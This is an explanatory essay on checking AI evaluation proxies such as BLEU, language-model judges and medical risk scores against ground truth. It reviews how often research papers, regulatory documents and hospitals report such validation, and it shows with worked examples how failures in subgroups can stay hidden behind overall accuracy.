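# Checking AI evaluation measures against ground truth, and how failures in subgroups go undetected

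## Proxies, ground truth and subgroups

People evaluate an AI system to find out how well it does a job, such as whether a chatbot's answers are correct or whether a hospital's risk model picks out the patients who are ill. The direct way to find out is to have competent people examine every case, or to wait and see what happens. Evaluators seldom have the money or patience for that, so they record and report a *proxy*, an easier measurement that they expect to rise and fall with the *target*, which is what they want to know about.

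### Why evaluators use proxies

Developers use proxies mostly to save money and time, and those reasons have changed little since 2002, when *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, proposed an automatic score for machine translation. Human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, and the work couldn't be reused on the next version of the system, but developers wanted to know each day whether yesterday's change had helped. BLEU costs almost nothing to run. It counts how many short sequences of words in the machine's output also appear in professional translations of the same text, and it penalises output that is too short.

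Papineni and colleagues, who invented BLEU, acknowledged that it needs to match human judgment only on average over a whole test set and often fails to match it on single sentences. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every professional translator happened to write "economy of East Asia". They argued that such accidents cancel out when one compares systems, because every system is scored the same way. That works if the accidents are evenly distributed, but many of the problems with proxies arise when they aren't.

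A newer alternative to word overlap is the *automated judge*, a program (today usually a language model) that scores another system's outputs. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% used a language-model judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, by which time human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Automated judges are attractive partly because other feedback is scarce or slow. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoMetrics* that a prototype has few users to give feedback, and that signals such as whether people keep using a product arrive too slowly to guide its development.

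Other proxies come from an institution's own records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to know who would need care in the coming year. The algorithm predicted spending instead, because insurance claims record spending and need is hard to determine from a patient's records.

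A benchmark result, meaning a score on a fixed set of test tasks, is also a proxy when people use it to judge how useful a system would be at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. They gave models the ordinary work of their own research group, Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and all of the work would have gone back for revision. The following month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard.

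### System error and proxy error

*Ground truth* is the most direct measurement of the target available. It may still contain errors, because doctors misdiagnose and raters get tired. *Validation* means comparing a proxy with ground truth on the same cases. The cases that have both measurements make up the *validation sample*.

All of this assumes that someone has defined the target. *Position* (2025), which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to generative AI, distinguishes a loose everyday concept from the explicit definition researchers settle on, and both of those from the instrument and the numbers it yields. This helps separate two questions that people tend to confuse, whether the definition is right and whether the instrument measures what was defined. Validation can help only with the second. If a team defines "helpful" as "the user pressed thumbs up", a judge might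 predict the thumbs perfectly and the team still wouldn't know whether the answers helped.

There are also two kinds of error. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has made a *system error* because it failed at its task. An automated judge that passes the answer has made a *proxy error* because it failed to measure how the chatbot did. A proxy error can also occur without a system error, when the judge fails a correct answer. A published score mixes the two kinds of error, so a bad score may come from a bad system or a bad judge, and a good score may come from a judge that misses mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes measurement error as the gap between the observed score and the concept it should represent, and distinguishes random from systematic error. Random error tends to average out over many cases, but systematic error remains, so collecting more cases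 makes the score more precise without correcting it.

Suppose evaluators want to measure proxy error. An expert checks 100 of a chatbot's answers, and an automated judge scores the same 100.

| | Expert: wrong | Expert: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Judge passes the answer | 2 | 82 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The bottom row holds the system error: the chatbot got 10 answers wrong. The proxy errors are the 2 wrong answers that the judge passed and the 8 correct ones that it flagged. *Sensitivity* is the share of true failures that a measure flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags, here 8 out of 90, or about 9%. Somebody who saw only the judge's output would report a failure rate of 16%, when the true rate is 10%. In general,

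reported failure rate = sensitivity × true failure rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true failure rate),

which here comes to 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.089 × 0.90 = 0.16.

The judge and the expert agree on 90 of the 100 answers, which sounds respectable. But a judge that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with the expert on 90, and its sensitivity would be zero. *Kappa* is a measure of agreement that allows for this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the standard formula,

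κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the table the judge flags 16% of answers and the expert marks 10% wrong. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would call an answer bad 1.6% of the time (0.16 × 0.10) and both would call it good 75.6% of the time (0.84 × 0.90). So p_e is 0.772 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or about 0.56. For the judge that passes everything, p_e is 0.90 and kappa is exactly 0. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

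The correction can make a large difference. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and raw agreement ran 34 to 41 points above kappa for every one of them. (Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, so chance correction probably doesn't account for the whole gap.)

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything, if nearly all cases fall in one category. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three law students check whether a model's analyses of human-rights cases contained each required step of reasoning. The students disagreed on only 11 of 240 items, yet their kappa was 0.14. The steps were almost always present, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. A low kappa can therefore come from a poor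 rater or a lopsided sample, and the table of ratings can help show which.

High agreement with low sensitivity also occurs in real data. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied grammar tests made of sentence pairs, in which one sentence should sound acceptable to a native speaker and the other should not. Test builders pay people to weed out bad pairs, and the study examined whether language models could do this instead. It used 348 English pairs, each with about 20 human judgments, and counted a pair as bad if no more than half the people chose the intended sentence. Models that simply picked the better sentence agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the bad pairs, while a single person caught 47%. These percentages are imprecise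 because there were only 19 bad pairs, of which the models caught two to four. On a larger set in Quebec French, with 112 bad pairs, the models caught 38–46% and a single person caught 50%.

Tang and Qu's other main finding, that a proxy's errors can coincide with those of the systems being tested, is more worrying. They ran ten language models on the tests. Among the pairs that people had judged sound, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main automated filter flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting everything the filter flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random did not raise it. The filter, itself a language model, tended to reject sound questions that language models get wrong. Filtering made the absolute scores too high but barely changed the ranking of the ten models, so the old argument for BLEU would still hold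 here.

### Subgroups

A *subgroup* is a set of cases that share a feature, such as language, sex, hospital or type of disease. *Disaggregated evaluation* means reporting a system's performance separately for each subgroup. It requires data on the feature, which often nobody has recorded. *Hidden stratification* means that the data contain unlabelled subgroups on which performance differs.

Both kinds of error can vary between subgroups. A chatbot may give worse answers in Swahili than in English, and its judge may also be worse at recognising a bad answer in Swahili. The judge's problem is an example of *group-dependent proxy error*, which means that a proxy is wrong more often, or in a different direction, in one subgroup than in another. Breaking results down by subgroup therefore helps only to the extent that the underlying measure is valid in each one. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024),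 in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, study the case in which a system learns to predict a proxy that relates differently to the target in different groups. Their main example is the health-care algorithm. It predicted spending well for both Black and White patients, so breaking down its prediction errors by race would not have revealed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Less money was spent on Black patients' care than on that of equally ill White patients.

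### Checks that look like validation

Evaluators often support a proxy with evidence that never touches ground truth. A common kind is agreement between automated judges. If two judges made their mistakes independently, their agreement would count for a lot, but they don't. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, took ten judges, built from five freely downloadable models with two prompts each, and compared their choices with trusted labels on 1,133 pairs of responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

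n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which for these ten comes to about 3.5.

Better judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues could see this only because they had trusted labels, without which the shared mistakes would have looked like consensus.

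Model judges can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. Raina and colleagues had three models rate how thorough each step of the legal reasoning was. The models were much more consistent with one another than the three students were, yet each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The study covered 22 cases, and the students' marks bunched near the top of the scale, which lowers correlations. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, shows a milder version of this pattern, with a correlation of about 0.83 between judges and about 0.65 between a judge and a human rater. Noise in the human ratings presumably explains some of that difference, since the human raters also agreed with each other less than the judges did.

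A paper can report both agreement between judges and validation against human labels, and keep the two separate. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, reports that its two judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses (kappa 0.942). It separately reports its only validation of the judges, an audit in which three people labelled 1,000 responses.

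Repeatability is even weaker evidence, because a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first will return the same verdict every time it sees the same case. Norman and colleagues gave judges each pair of answers in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability but missed the even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

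Testing a system on new data is good practice because it exposes systems that have merely memorised their training cases. But if the same proxy supplies the scores on the new data, the proxy error remains. The health-care algorithm could have passed a test on later years' spending without anyone learning how ill the patients were. Mhasawade and colleagues argue more generally that scoring a model against a biased proxy can hide the harm the proxy causes.

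Only a comparison with ground truth can reveal such errors, and it takes the money and time that evaluators used proxies to save. The first question is therefore how often they make the comparison. The second is what they can still miss when they do, if the proxy is accurate overall but fails in a subgroup.

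## How often the measures are checked

No single count covers all of AI evaluation. Reviewers have examined research papers, the documents that accompany medical products and a survey of American hospitals, and the share with some kind of check ranges from 0% to 82%. Much of that variation arises because the reviewers used different denominators and different definitions of a check.

### Research papers

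Yang and colleagues made the largest count, in the same review of 3,334 text-generation papers that charted the rise of automated judges. Researchers used a language-model judge in 679 of the papers. In 433 of those they also had people evaluate the outputs, and in 254 they explicitly compared the judge's scores with the people's. Those 254 papers make up

- 58.7% of the 433 papers with both a judge and human evaluation,
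- 37.4% of the 679 papers with a judge,
- 7.6% of all 3,334 papers.

All three percentages are arithmetically correct, but the 37.4% measures how often researchers who rely on a judge check it. The 58.7% overstates that rate because it leaves out 246 papers with no human ratings, where a check was impossible. The 7.6% understates it because most of the 3,334 papers it counts used no judge.

The review also reports that researchers validated a judge in 16% of all papers from 2025, including those that didn't use one. Since 46% of that year's papers used a judge, the validation rate among those papers was about 35%, slightly below the rate for the whole period. Validated judges are far more common than they were in 2022, mostly because more papers use judges.

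Yang and colleagues also relied on a proxy, using a language model to decide whether each of the 433 papers contained a comparison. To validate the model, researchers read a sample of 90 papers by hand and agreed with it on 88.9% of them. At that rate, the model misclassified about 48 of the 433 papers. Even if all these errors were in the same direction, the share of papers using a judge that included a check would still be between roughly 30% and 44%.

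Many of the missing checks would have been cheap. In 179 papers researchers had both a judge and human evaluation but published no comparison, and in 76% of those the judge and the people had scored at least one quality in common, such as fluency. That makes about 137 papers whose authors had already paid for the ratings. If all of them had published the comparison, the 37% would have been about 58%. (Some may have used the judge and the people on different outputs, in which case the comparison would have taken more work.)

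A paper also counts as having a check if the researchers validated the judge on one quality and then used it for others. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues annotated by hand, the judges' ratings correlated moderately well with people's on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. Two annotators who went through 50 papers with automatic metrics of any kind found that only 21–36% of the mentions of a metric identified the quality it was supposed to measure, so it is often unclear what a check should test.

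The rate is lower in research on methods that estimate how confident a language model should be in its answer. A good method gives correct answers more confidence than wrong ones, so researchers who test one need to know which answers were correct. For *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) ran a keyword search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, and sorted the results by hand, which left 67 papers from 2020 to 2026. In 61 of them, researchers used an automated measure to decide which answers were correct. The measure was most often a language model, but many researchers used word overlap or exact matching. They validated the measure against human judgments in 14 of the 61 papers (23%). In seven papers, Ilia and Aziz couldn't work out how the answers were judged.

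They also found that validating a judge doesn't show whether a study's conclusion holds. They ranked seven confidence methods using human labels for four small models' answers to 300 questions, then ranked them again using automated judges of varying quality. With the good judges, the method that was best according to the human labels had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3, depending on the model and the questions. With the poor judges, it often came fourth to sixth. A judge's accuracy only roughly predicted how much it distorted the ranking, because it also mattered whether its mistakes fell on answers with high or low confidence. Researchers would have to validate the ranking as well as the judge, and Ilia and Aziz found that this is even rarer.

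Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) searched six databases and followed up citations for *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, and found 49 studies in which a language model acted as judge. Thirteen of these studies had no human evaluators, 21 had one to four, ten had 5 to 19, and five had 20 or more, so only 31% had at least five. Six studies did not report their evaluators' qualifications.

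These studies used experts in different ways. In some, experts produced reference answers, and the researchers compared the judge's scores with those. In others, experts rated the same outputs as the judge. In a third group, experts reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts and said whether they seemed sound. Li and colleagues consider reference answers the strongest method because they provide a standard that doesn't depend on the judge. Reviewing verdicts yields no case-by-case comparison, so it can't be used to calculate the judge's sensitivity or false alarm rate. The 73% is therefore an upper limit on validation in the strict sense.

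Li and colleagues also counted tests for bias in the judge. They found such tests in 13 of the 49 studies, for example swapping the order of two answers. Only one study included a test of whether the judge's scores varied with the patient's race, gender or social position, which is the test that would expose a proxy error that depends on the patient's group.

Automated judges are especially tempting where human raters are hard to find, as they are for many *low-resource languages*, meaning languages with little data for training and testing models. Doğruöz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, found 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource work in which a language model judged outputs. In 23 of them (70%) researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. The words "at least one" hide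 a good deal, as a tally of the paper-by-paper annotations shows:

| Where researchers compared the judge with trusted labels | Papers |
|---|---|
| In every language it judged | 15 |
| In some of the languages | 3 |
| In English only | 2 |
| In languages they did not specify | 3 |
| Nowhere | 10 |

Mendonca and colleagues, for example, built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, then compared it with human ratings in English, for which a rated dataset already existed. People also had the least reason to doubt the judge in English. In three of the ten papers without a comparison, researchers tested whether the judge was consistent with itself, a much weaker check.

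Doğruöz and colleagues conclude that validation is not rare, but that researchers often skip it for low-resource languages. Their annotations support this only in part. Of the 19 papers that covered at least one low-resource language, 10 had a check in every language, compared with only 5 of the other 14. The number of languages seems to matter more. Six papers covered 18 or more languages, and none of them included a comparison of the judge with trusted labels in every language. These numbers are small, and counting papers gives a judge of 37 languages the same weight as a judge of one. But low-resource languages tend to appear in papers that cover many languages, so they can go unchecked even if researchers who focus on them are fairly careful.

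The 70% in this review and the 37% in Yang and colleagues' are compatible. Doğruöz and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "judge" and "evaluator", which favours papers that study the judge itself. Yang and colleagues used full texts, so they probably included many papers that only use a judge to produce some of their results.

### Medical products

A sound validation study of a medical product can still report a single accuracy figure for everybody, and that figure can be good even when accuracy is much worse in a small group. Reviewers of medical AI have therefore tended to count results by subgroup.

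Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 peer-reviewed studies that validated commercial radiology products for *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. Of these, 392 reported how many patients they had by sex, age band, or race or ethnicity, 83 reported the product's performance for at least two such groups, and 77 (14% of the total) reported both the performance and the number of patients behind it. Results by age (67 studies) and by sex (62) were much more common than results by race or ethnicity (nine). Of the 67 studies with results by age, 27 left out how many patients were in each age group, so a reader can't tell how far to trust those results.

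The percentage depends on whether one counts studies or products. The 77 studies with subgroup results cover 52 of the 252 products in the review, or about 21%. More than half the products had only one validation study of any kind, while nine had ten or more. The most studied was Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays, with subgroup results in 16 of its 34 studies. One author did all the searching and data entry, so some studies may have been missed or misclassified.

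Regulators' documents report subgroup results even less often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it allows on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Sixty of them (8.7%) gave performance by subgroup. Sex was again the most common division (49 devices), followed by age (37) and race or ethnicity (17). One summary gave results by skin tone. Only 24% of the summaries gave a sensitivity, and three reported patient outcomes, such as survival.

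Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, used a later version of the same list, which had grown to 903 devices by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). Of those 505 devices, 145 (29%) had information on sex subgroups and 117 (23%) on age subgroups. These shares are much higher than the 8.7% in the earlier study, at least partly because the two studies counted differently. As shares of all 903 devices, they fall to 16% and 13%. Windecker and colleagues also recorded whether information on subgroups was available, which may mean only the number of women and men in the study, whereas Lin and colleagues required separate performance figures.

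The lowest count comes from Japan. In *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) examined the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that the Japanese regulator had approved as stand-alone software by the end of 2024. A package insert is the legally required leaflet that describes for doctors what a product does and how well it works. None of the 20 inserts gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the test patients, and 16 gave the number of cases with no breakdown. None gave performance by any of these characteristics.

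Three of the Japanese inserts did report performance separately for each make of scanner. One, for a program that marks possible nodules on chest scans, listed similar sensitivity on four makes (65–69%), but false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.9 per patient. This breakdown is useful to a hospital that owns the make with the highest rate, and it shows that manufacturers can fit subgroup results into an insert.

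### Hospitals

A hospital that buys a predictive model can test it on its own patients, whatever the manufacturer has published. The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology every year, and in 2023 and 2024 it asked about such tests. Hospitals with predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of falling or being readmitted, reported what share of their models they had evaluated on local data for accuracy and for bias. They could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know".

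In 2024, 82% of these hospitals had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% had done so for bias, almost the same as in 2023 (80% and 73%). The share that had evaluated all or most of their models rose more, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

Much lower figures from the same survey have also been published. A study of the 2023 answers in the journal *Health Affairs*, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, found that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the university's summary, *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, specifies that these were local evaluations. Neither source gives the share of its models a hospital had to evaluate in order to count. The study almost certainly counted only hospitals that evaluated all or most of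 their models, because its 44% matches the "all or most" figure for bias, its 61% is close to the 63% for accuracy, and both are far below the figures for any models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which analyses the 2024 answers, also counts hospitals this way. In 2023, then, fewer than half of these hospitals checked most of their models for bias, but nearly three-quarters checked some.

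*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) gives the bias figure, 44%, as a share of the 65% of hospitals that used the tools, although phrases such as "61% of hospitals" sound like a share of all hospitals. The smaller base is sensible because a hospital without models has none to evaluate. As a share of all hospitals, the 44% would be about 29%.

Evaluation also varies between hospitals. In 2024, 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had checked all or most of their models for bias, compared with 31% of independent hospitals. For accuracy, the figures were 76% for system hospitals and 41% for independent ones, down from 44% for independent hospitals the year before. Part of the gap between the two groups may come from how the survey counts evaluations, because hospitals in one system often share models and a single evaluation at head office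 could count once for every hospital in the system.

### The main counts

| Source | Cases | What counts as a check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Text-generation papers with a language-model judge, 2020–2025 | Comparison of judge with people | 254 of 679 (37%) |
| Ilia and Aziz | Papers on model confidence with automated correctness judgments, 2020–2026 | Comparison of judge with people | 14 of 61 (23%) |
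| Li and colleagues | Healthcare studies with a language-model judge | Any human evaluator | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Li and colleagues | Same | Test of the judge for demographic bias | 1 of 49 (2%) |
| Doğruöz and colleagues | Multilingual or low-resource papers with a language-model judge | Comparison with trusted labels in at least one language | 23 of 33 (70%) |
| Doğruöz and colleagues | Same | Comparison in every language judged | 15 of 33 (45%) |
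| Walston and colleagues | Validation studies of commercial radiology AI | Performance and patient numbers by sex, age or race | 77 of 545 (14%) |
| Lin and colleagues | US devices, 1995 to July 2023 | Performance by subgroup in the FDA summary | 60 of 691 (9%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | US devices up to August 2024 | A clinical performance study of any kind | 505 of 903 (56%) |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | Japanese radiology software, up to the end of 2024 | Performance by sex, age or nationality in the package insert | 0 of 20 |
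| Hospital survey, 2024 | US hospitals with predictive models | Local test of accuracy | 71% for all or most models, 82% for any |
| Hospital survey, 2024 | Same | Local test for bias | 57% for all or most models, 74% for any |

### Unreported and undone checks

Apart from the hospital survey, all of these counts come from documents, so they show only what people chose to write down. Subgroup results are documented for 9% of American devices, but some of the other 91% may also have been tested on subgroups.

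Windecker and colleagues found that the FDA documents state that the company ran no clinical performance study for 218 of the 903 devices, and don't say either way for another 180. The share of devices without such a study is therefore between 24%, if only explicit statements count, and 44%, if silence means there was no study. The documents don't narrow that range further. Companies had little reason to disclose more, since 97% of the devices reached the market by a route that requires the manufacturer to show the device is equivalent to one already on sale, which doesn't necessarily take a clinical study.

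A short document is especially weak evidence that a check never happened. Kikuchi and colleagues chose the inserts because doctors look there first, but they acknowledge that technical details missing from them may appear in company white papers or journal articles. Similarly, 18 studies of Lunit Insight CXR reported no subgroup results but 16 others did, so someone who read only one of the 18 might wrongly conclude that nobody had done the analysis.

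In some cases, though, a check was clearly possible. Walston and colleagues found 366 studies that recorded how many patients of each sex were tested, but only 59 reported performance by sex. In the other 307, the researchers evidently had the information for a rough comparison. They may have skipped it, found nothing they thought worth reporting, or had too few patients for a useful answer. Walston and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the datasets used to test tuberculosis software may be too small to compare the sexes. The 137 or so text-generation papers with unused human ratings are a similar case. Researchers may also be quicker to publish a comparison when the judge does well. If so, published agreement rates are too high, and a count of published comparisons can't reveal this.

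The hospital survey has the opposite weakness, because it records what hospitals say about themselves. The answers usually come from the chief information officer or whoever else knows most about the hospital's computer systems, and nobody asks for a copy of the evaluation. About half the hospitals responded in 2024. The association's weights correct for differences such as size and ownership, but not for any tendency of conscientious hospitals to respond more often.

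In 2024, 15% of hospitals with predictive models didn't know whether they had evaluated them for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they had evaluated them for bias. Together with the hospitals that had evaluated at least some models, these make up 97% and 95% of the total, so very few hospitals said they had evaluated none. At most of the hospitals that didn't report an evaluation, the person who filled in the form didn't know whether one had been done. That isn't reassuring, but it doesn't mean the models went unchecked.

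A "yes" also doesn't guarantee that the hospital compared the predictions with the right ground truth. The survey gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, but has no question about what the hospital compared the predictions with. If a hospital had used only spending records to test the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it could truthfully have answered that it had evaluated the model for accuracy.

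A related difficulty is that reviewers count a small, token validation the same as a thorough one. Among the healthcare studies with any human involvement, the median number of evaluators was three, while HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, involved 262 physicians. The number of evaluators is only a rough guide to quality, since three specialists who each check hundreds of cases may find more failures than twenty who each check a handful. The number of failures in the sample also matters, as the grammar tests showed.

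The counts from documents probably understate how often somebody ran a check, and the survey probably overstates how often the check was a good one. Whether a check was unreported or never done matters less to a buyer or a patient than to a historian of the field, because nobody outside the company can evaluate a test that the company doesn't disclose.

### What is improving

The clearest progress is in the device summaries the FDA publishes. Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before 2021 with those cleared since, because the agency made recommendations that year on transparency and monitoring bias. Subgroup results appeared for 2.5% of the earlier devices and 19.3% of the later ones. The share of devices whose companies put test data online also rose, from 1.6% to 28.4%. But the share of summaries with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

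Walston and colleagues found no such rise in the journals. The odds that a study gave subgroup results grew by an estimated 3.9% with each year of publication, but the uncertainty ranges from a fall of about 4% a year to a rise of about 13%, so the data are consistent with no change. Studies did become more likely to report patients' demographics, especially age. Manufacturer sponsorship made no clear difference to whether studies gave subgroup results, but the estimate is so imprecise that sponsorship could have halved the odds or nearly doubled them.

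The two findings are compatible. The share of FDA summaries that give performance by subgroup rose from almost nothing to 19%, roughly level with the share of journal studies that do, which is about 15%. The regulator's recommendations may have helped, but a comparison of before and after can't separate their effect from that of growing public attention to bias in medical AI. Neither review covers the last two years, since Lin and colleagues' list of devices ends in July 2023 and Walston and colleagues searched for studies in November 2024.

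Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had evaluated any of their models for bias barely changed, but the share that had evaluated all or most of them rose by 13 percentage points. Hospitals that already checked some of their models seem to have started checking more of them.

There is less sign of change among researchers who use automated judges. About a third of those who used one in 2025 validated it, much as in earlier years. Yang and colleagues found that papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, after allowing for year, task and conference. So researchers who adopt judges have generally not given up on human raters, and many already have the human ratings they need to check the judge.

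Meanwhile, the amount to check is growing quickly. The hospital survey's questions on evaluation covered predictive models, but Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was writing up consultations from recordings. Someone has to compare the note with the recording to check a write-up, whereas a hospital can check a forecast of readmissions against its own records a few weeks later.

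## How an overall check can miss a failing subgroup

An overall figure is an average, so a small subgroup can do badly without moving it much, even when the ground truth is perfect and covers every case. If the proxy is also less accurate in that subgroup, splitting its scores by group may not reveal the failure either.

### How much an average can hide

Suppose a product's overall sensitivity is S, and a subgroup supplies a share x of the cases. If the sensitivity is s in the subgroup and t among everyone else, then

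S = x·s + (1 − x)·t.

For a fixed S, s is lowest when t is highest, and t can't be more than 1. Putting t = 1 and solving for s gives

lowest possible s = 1 − (1 − S)/x.

1 − S is the share of cases that the product missed, and the formula gives the result if all of those misses fell in the subgroup. If the misses outnumber the subgroup's cases, the formula gives a negative number, and the true minimum is zero.

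Walston and colleagues work this out for Lunit Insight CXR, the chest X-ray program. Its published sensitivities average 84%, and women make up 47% of the patients on average. The sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as about 66% (1 − 0.16/0.47) while the overall figure stayed at 84%. For smaller groups, it could be much lower. Asian patients make up about 14% of a typical dataset, so the program could miss every diseased patient among them and still have an overall sensitivity of 84%.

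There is a slip in this calculation, although the formula is fine. Sensitivity concerns only people who have the disease, so x has to be the subgroup's share of the diseased. Walston and colleagues used women's share of all patients, which is the same number only if the disease is equally common in both sexes. Take 100 diseased patients, of whom the program misses 16. If 47 of the 100 are women, the worst case is that it catches 31 of the 47, or 66%. If only 30 are women, the worst case is 14 out of 30, or 47%. (For a false alarm rate, x would be the subgroup's share of the healthy.)

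The result is a worst case, because it assumes the program performs perfectly for everyone else. Walston and colleagues don't suggest that the program does worse on women. The calculation shows how far a subgroup's sensitivity could fall below the overall figure. If overall sensitivity is 99%, a subgroup with 47% of the people with the disease can't be below about 98%, but a subgroup with 5% of them could be as low as 80%.

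*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) estimates the worst average performance among all subgroups of a given size, and the smallest subgroup size at which that worst case is still acceptable. The subgroups don't have to be named in advance, but the method requires the system's results on individual cases.

Evaluators can keep an average from hiding a failing subgroup by reporting results for each subgroup, but only if those results are correct.

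### When the proxy is worse in one group

The earlier formula for the reported failure rate also applies within each group. The flagged rate, or the share of cases that a judge flags, equals sensitivity × failure rate + false alarm rate × (1 − failure rate). All three quantities on the right can differ between groups. If the system fails more often in one group and the judge has lower sensitivity there, the two differences have opposite effects on the flagged rate and can cancel out.

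In this invented example, errors in two subgroups cancel exactly. A chatbot holds 10,000 conversations, 9,000 in language A and 1,000 in language B. An automated judge and experts both score all of them, and the experts' verdicts serve as ground truth.

| | Language A | Language B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| Failures the judge flags | 405 | 40 | 445 |
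| Sound conversations the judge flags | 171 | 24 | 195 |
| **True failure rate** | **5%** | **20%** | **6.5%** |
| **Flagged rate** | **6.4%** | **6.4%** | **6.4%** |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 20% | 68% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Agreement with experts | 97.6% | 81.6% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

The chatbot fails in 5% of conversations in language A and 20% in language B, but the judge flags 6.4% of conversations in each. In A, the judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.064). In B, it catches only 20% of the failures and wrongly flags 3% of the other conversations (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.064). A developer who breaks the judge's scores down by language will therefore find no gap.

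Overall validation doesn't help much either. The judge agrees with the experts on 96% of conversations, its kappa is a respectable 0.67, and its overall flagged rate is within 0.1 points of the truth. The 81.6% agreement in language B is also misleading, because a judge that passed every conversation in B without reading it would score 80%. The failure shows up in the sensitivity and kappa for language B, and the developer needs expert verdicts on conversations in B to calculate either.

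Overall agreement can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that Meta tested on 1,000 labelled responses, about 8% of which broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and the other caught 57%. The judge that caught fewer had the higher overall accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless responses.

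Collot and colleagues also show what happens when a judge's error rates are the same everywhere. The difference in flagged rates between any two sets of cases is then

flagged gap = (sensitivity − false alarm rate) × true gap.

The quantity in brackets is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Collot and colleagues use the formula to compare models, but it applies equally to groups. If the judge worked as well in language B as it does in A, J would be 0.88 in both, and the judge would flag 19.6% of the conversations in B. The 15-point gap would appear as 13.2 points, which would be easy to notice.

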